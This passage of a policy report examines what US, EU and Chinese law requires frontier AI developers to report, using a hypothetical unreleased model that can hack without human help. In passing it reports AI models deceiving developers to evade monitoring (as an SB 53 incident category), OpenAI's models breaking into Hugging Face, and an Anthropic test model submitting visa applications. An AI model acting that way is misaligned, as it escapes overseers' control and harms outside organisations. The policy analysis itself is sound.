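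CAISI's independence is also in doubt. In April the White House removed a new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. The next director resigned within months, and the head of NIST now fills in, ABC News reports. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer. Senator Ted Budd wrote about the reported order in *CAISI Letter* (2026) to two White House officials, Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Under the planned move to the White House, three senior CAISI officials would report to the same two men, according to Reuters.

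An agency in this position could pass a warning to network defenders, but developers and the public would have good reason to doubt that it would treat favored and unpopular companies alike. A fixed term for the director and a legal duty to share reports with Congress would help more than a larger budget. Both need legislation, and hiring and training new examiners would take time.

Congress can require the first reports before the agency is fully staffed, because three people are enough to read a one-page notice and call the right department. If the law also requires developers to keep their test records from the first day, examiners who arrive a year later can use them to check what the companies reported.

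## What current law makes developers report

Suppose a large company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP. The model crosses the company's own threshold for hacking without human help. Staff use it internally, the company never releases it, and nothing goes wrong. As of December 2026, no American or Chinese law on frontier AI obliges the company to tell the government any of this. EU law might require a notice about the computing power, but not about the hacking ability.

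The case is realistic, given how little compute most of Anthropic's 2026 models took and how heavily its staff used the unreleased Model 2.

| Rules | Who is covered | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023 and Commerce proposal of 2024 (ended in 2025) | Models above 10^26 FLOP; very large computing clusters | Quarterly, under the proposal | Commerce Department | $10,000 and a year in prison |
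| California, SB 53 | Models above 10^26 FLOP; some duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million | Incidents: 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk. Internal risk: every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services; for 24-hour reports, a suitable authority such as the police | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Same as California | Incidents: 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at risk. Internal risk: every three months, or another agreed schedule | An office in the Department of Financial Services; 24-hour reports as in California | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
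| EU AI Act and code of practice | General-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP, and others the Commission designates | Compute notice: two weeks. Serious incidents: 2 to 15 days under the code | European Commission | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| China's filing rules | Public services that could sway opinion | Algorithm filing: 10 working days after launch | Cyberspace Administration of China | 100,000 yuan under the algorithm rules |
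| Executive Order 14409 | Models with advanced hacking skills, as judged by the National Security Agency | Up to 30 days' access before trusted partners get the model | Federal agencies | None, because it is voluntary |

### The federal rules that ended in 2025

The United States briefly had a broader reporting duty. In October 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial readiness, to make companies report their training plans, how they protected model weights and what their safety tests found. Those tests included checking whether a model could find and exploit software flaws. The White House said in January 2024 that it had begun requiring these reports.

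In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent quarterly reporting system. A company would notify the department if it had trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP that quarter or planned to within six months. The department would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer.

For models above the threshold, this came close to milestone reporting, because officials would have seen the results of hacking tests without waiting for a release or a disaster. The model in the example falls below the threshold, so the company would not have had to report it. The order also covered clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 of the chips described earlier, so the company might have had to report its data center. That report would not have covered the model's hacking ability.

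President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before Commerce had finished the rule.

### California

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The company in the example could therefore add 2 × 10^25 FLOP of training before the law applied to the model. The reporting duties cover only a developer's frontier models, so this model would not be covered even if the company had other, larger ones.

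Staff responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents can still report to the state attorney general or a federal authority if they reasonably believe that the company's work poses a specific and substantial danger. The law's whistleblower section covers general-purpose models of any size, as long as the employer has trained, or begun training, at least one frontier model. It protects these staff from retaliation but doesn't require them or the company to report anything.

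If the model had taken 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, the company would have to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries would be due every three months unless the company chose another reasonable schedule.

That summary might not mention the hacking result. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A company could honestly conclude that its security makes such an attack too unlikely to meet that definition. Officials would then receive a reassuring risk assessment and might never learn that the model could break into a network by itself.

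California considered a rule closer to milestone reporting. An analysis by the California Assembly (2025) describes committee amendments that would have required developers to disclose when a model exceeded a capability threshold and what they had done in response. The final law requires developers to describe their thresholds in a published safety framework. Large developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results when they release a frontier model. They don't have to publish these summaries for a model they never release, and sharing a model with outside evaluators doesn't count as a release.

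A large developer could create a milestone duty for itself by promising in its framework to notify officials when a frontier model passes a hacking test. The promise would be enforceable, because the state can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. But the risk of a fine gives cautious companies a reason to promise less, and a developer can remove the promise as long as it publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days.

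California's fines are also small, at no more than $1 million per violation. A company with $65 billion in annual revenue, roughly Anthropic's level in September 2026, takes in $1 million in about eight minutes. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be nearly $2 billion. California also requires smaller frontier developers to report incidents, but only large developers face the law's civil penalty.

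### Why the Hugging Face break-in did not count

SB 53 recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- Outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

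Only the last can apply before anyone gets hurt, so it is the part of the law most like an early warning. But it concerns a model's behavior rather than its capabilities, and a model can be very good at hacking without deceiving its developer.

These definitions leave out some serious events. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state officials concluded the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models did not meet the reporting threshold. Even a fatal attack might not count. If criminals bought a frontier model and used it to shut down a hospital, and three patients died, nobody would have stolen the weights or lost control of the model, and the deaths would fall far short of 50.

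OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation. Developers would have to watch for conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information. Because of the word "could", the rule might cover a successful attack on a simulated network, which would bring it close to a hacking milestone. It still wouldn't cover the model in the example unless the state also lowered the compute threshold.

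### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes most of its definitions from California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's client alert. The text is in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The model in the example also falls below the RAISE Act's compute threshold, so the company would have nothing to report.

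For larger models, New York's rules are somewhat stronger. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. It can't change the three-month schedule for internal-risk summaries unless the state agrees. The office may also pass those summaries to other government bodies. California's law expressly allows officials to send incident reports to the federal government but contains no such permission for the summaries, which are the reports most likely to mention an unreleased model's abilities.

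New York's new office can also add reporting requirements by regulation if they promote safety and transparency, so it could create a milestone report without a new statute. The report could cover only models above 10^26 FLOP that are developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. This is probably the shortest legal route to mandatory milestone reporting in the United States.

Large developers must also file a disclosure statement at least every two years, but it covers their owners, offices and contacts, not their models' abilities. The final law leaves out the outside audits and whistleblower protections that were in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

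Illinois has enacted a similar law, SB 315. The elements that AEI identifies as central to all three states' laws do not include a duty to report a new capability when it appears.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act has a lower compute threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The model in the example took eight times that. The company has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. But the notice only has to show that the model meets the threshold, so the company could leave out the hacking result.

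The company might not owe even that notice. The Act mainly covers models that companies place on the EU market, and it exempts research and development before then. One of its recitals, which guide interpretation, also excludes a company's own model if the company uses it for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. This exclusion probably covers a model that only helps researchers run experiments, but it might not cover one that writes essential code for the company's public chatbot.

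A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply with the Act. Most of the large American developers signed its safety chapter, though Meta refused. Signatories give the Commission's AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards by the time they put the model on the market. They also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their existing models have reached.

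That estimate is the closest thing in current rules to advance notice of a milestone. It could help officials plan their own testing, but it is a forecast, and the code doesn't set a deadline for reporting that an unreleased model has crossed a tier.

On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, test models, restrict their sale and fine their developers. These powers are much stronger than California's, but officials have to know enough about a model to ask the right questions, so a company with an undisclosed internal model can still be hard to supervise.

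### China

China's filing rules mainly cover services offered to the public. Under the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, a company whose service could sway public opinion or mobilize people must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm. The measures exclude companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China.

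The company in the example would therefore have nothing to file. Releasing the model might not reveal its hacking skill either, because the security assessments focus on illegal content, discrimination and the sources of training data, and a model with that skill can still give politically acceptable answers.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump's order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is the only current American measure in the table whose threshold is a capability. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models have enough hacking skill to be "covered frontier models", with the help of classified tests. Training compute is not a criterion, so the model in the example could qualify.

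But the framework is voluntary. A developer may ask whether its model qualifies and may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. If the developer doesn't plan a release, the 30-day period never starts. The order also states that it doesn't authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance.

Classifying the tests makes it harder for developers to train models to pass or fail them. But a classified threshold would be hard to turn into a legal duty, because a company can't know it has reached a level it isn't allowed to see. A mandatory version would need either a public threshold or a requirement to let the government test every model that might plausibly reach a classified one.

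An earlier draft called for access up to 90 days before release (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Industry representatives argued that the longer period would delay their products, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

Officials have still affected releases, by asking OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 and by restricting Anthropic's newer models in June. The order could not have authorized a general licensing system, so the government would need another legal basis to make such delays routine and compulsory. Unlike a request from the White House, a statute could set a time limit and let the company appeal. A company that depends on government contracts may also find such a request hard to refuse.

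### What would change the answer

Changing one or two facts in the example shows which facts matter under each set of rules. The table assumes that the company signed the EU code.

| Change to the example | California and New York | European Union | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No report | At most, a compute notice | No duty |
| Training took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP | Summaries of any internal-risk assessments | At most, a compute notice | No duty |
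| The company sells the model | No report | Compute notice and model report | Voluntary access |
| The company sells the model, and it causes a fatal incident | No duty, though California encourages a report | Incident report, within 10 days for a death | No duty |
| Training took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and the company sells the model | Public report on risk assessments and their results, plus the internal summaries | Compute notice and model report | Voluntary access |

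Compute use, a scheduled date, a release or an incident can trigger a mandatory report in these cases, but the hacking result itself does not. Most American reporting duties with deadlines of hours or days concern incidents, while the reports most likely to reveal a capability are due quarterly or at release. Current law therefore mostly requires developers to report incidents and publish safety plans, which provides a little information about milestones when developers choose to include it.

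### What the rules have produced so far

The public can't yet see how many reports California has received. Developers can submit incident reports and internal-risk summaries confidentially through Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, and both are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must publish an annual report with anonymous, combined information about incidents. The law doesn't require it to publish anything about the internal-risk summaries, so outsiders may never learn whether they are useful.

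California has obtained some information by investigating. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation of OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in and later served a subpoena for details of its models' security (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). On November 16 Bonta sued the company, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Investigators can get far more detail with a subpoena than from a one-page notice, but they first have to know that something happened. They knew about this break-in because OpenAI had disclosed it.

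California may soon require more. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed a tougher bill two years earlier, ordered agencies to develop new safety rules (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The resulting recommendations, published on November 18, call for state safety standards, broader incident reporting, and independent testing during training, development and deployment (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). Under the plan, the state could also order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement.

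Testing during development would do the most to uncover the model in the example, provided the state also covered models below 10^26 FLOP. SB 53's definitions now matter at least as much as the list of things to report, and the law already requires the Department of Technology to recommend updates to them every year, starting by January 1, 2027.

The White House is relying on an accord that the heads of leading AI companies signed in September. President Trump called it "morally binding", meaning that a company can break it without breaking the law. The president's Super Intelligence Force is now working out how to implement it. Stan reports that Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary, is building a system for laboratories to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems.

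That list consists almost entirely of incidents. "Other problems" could include a dangerous test result, but the example involves no problem of the kind the system names. The task force's 120-day period ends around February 12, 2027. At its first meeting, the task force commissioned a report on risks, including "model control and accountability", but did not discuss new laws or rules. Its first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, another event that already had effects outside the company.

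In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, Ziosi (2026) defends starting with flexible laws like SB 53. Because companies have most of the technical knowledge, the law lets them design their own safeguards but requires them to disclose evidence, which can then guide later policy. This is a reasonable way to begin when nobody knows which rules will work. But it depends on the evidence reaching officials, and SB 53's reporting requirements have a large gap where developers know the most. The report itself calls for better information on serious incidents and for a response to recursive self-improvement.

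### Compelled speech

American companies could argue that a reporting law violates the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak. Courts usually let the government require companies to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about their products, but they are much more skeptical when it requires opinions on disputed subjects.

Two decisions from 2024 show the risk. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the same court blocked a requirement that online businesses assess whether their services could expose children to harmful material. The assessments would have gone to the state, which had to keep them confidential, so courts may block a reporting law even if the reports stay confidential.

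A milestone report is easier to defend legally than the reports California already requires, because it contains facts that someone can check, such as "The model completed the simulated attack in six of ten attempts." California's reports also cover whether a company's internal use of a model creates a catastrophic risk, which is partly a matter of opinion. Lawmakers can reduce the legal danger by asking developers for the test, the result and who has access, and letting officials judge the risk.

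The Toxic Substances Control Act is also a useful precedent from outside AI. A chemical manufacturer that obtains information reasonably supporting the conclusion that a substance poses a substantial risk must immediately inform the Environmental Protection Agency, even if nobody has fallen ill. A duty to report a dangerous AI capability would work much the same way, although software is more closely tied to speech than chemicals are.

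### Compliance costs

Paperwork is a weak objection to mandatory reporting by large developers. In 2024 the Commerce Department estimated that its quarterly reporting system would take about 5,000 hours a year in total and that no more than 15 companies exceeded its thresholds. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or two months of full-time work for one person. Legal fees would add to the cost, but the companies would already have paid for the tests.

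Smaller companies have more reason to worry, because lowering the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP would subject more of them to the rules. A university laboratory may also have no compliance staff. Continuing to limit the heaviest duties to developers above a set revenue would solve much of this problem. The law could still require a laboratory below that level to send a short notice if it found a listed dangerous capability.

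Differences between state laws also add work, though less than one might expect from the number of laws. A company that reports every incident within 72 hours meets both New York's and California's deadlines, except in emergencies. Both states can also accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting standard, although New York would still require copies of the reports. Filing a notice costs a company far less than delaying a product, as long as the release doesn't have to wait for the notice.

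### Federal override of state law

Opponents of state AI laws argue that a few legislatures shouldn't set policy for the whole country. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court. Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* says the June order builds on that policy. But an executive order can't cancel a state statute by itself. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* advises companies to assume that the California and New York requirements remain valid, because any challenge would take further agency action or a court case.

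Challengers are likely to argue in court that these laws burden interstate commerce too heavily. New York has limited its act to models with some connection to the state, which may help the act survive such a challenge. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law on the treatment of pigs even though most of the affected farms were in other states. That decision makes the argument harder to win, though AI companies could try to show a heavier burden than the farmers did.

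Congress can override state law, but it has been reluctant to do so without replacing it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In October 2026, The Next Web reported on a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would override some state laws and let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress, and Anthropic promised to rewrite the wording on state laws because it was "not precise enough".

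A single federal rule would work better for milestone reporting than separate state rules. The federal government has the intelligence agencies and most of the people who could act on a warning about hacking or biological weapons, whereas a state emergency office would often have to pass the report on. But if Congress overrode the state laws before creating a federal reporting duty, officials would lose the internal-risk summaries, which are the only regular reports that American law now requires on models the public can't use.
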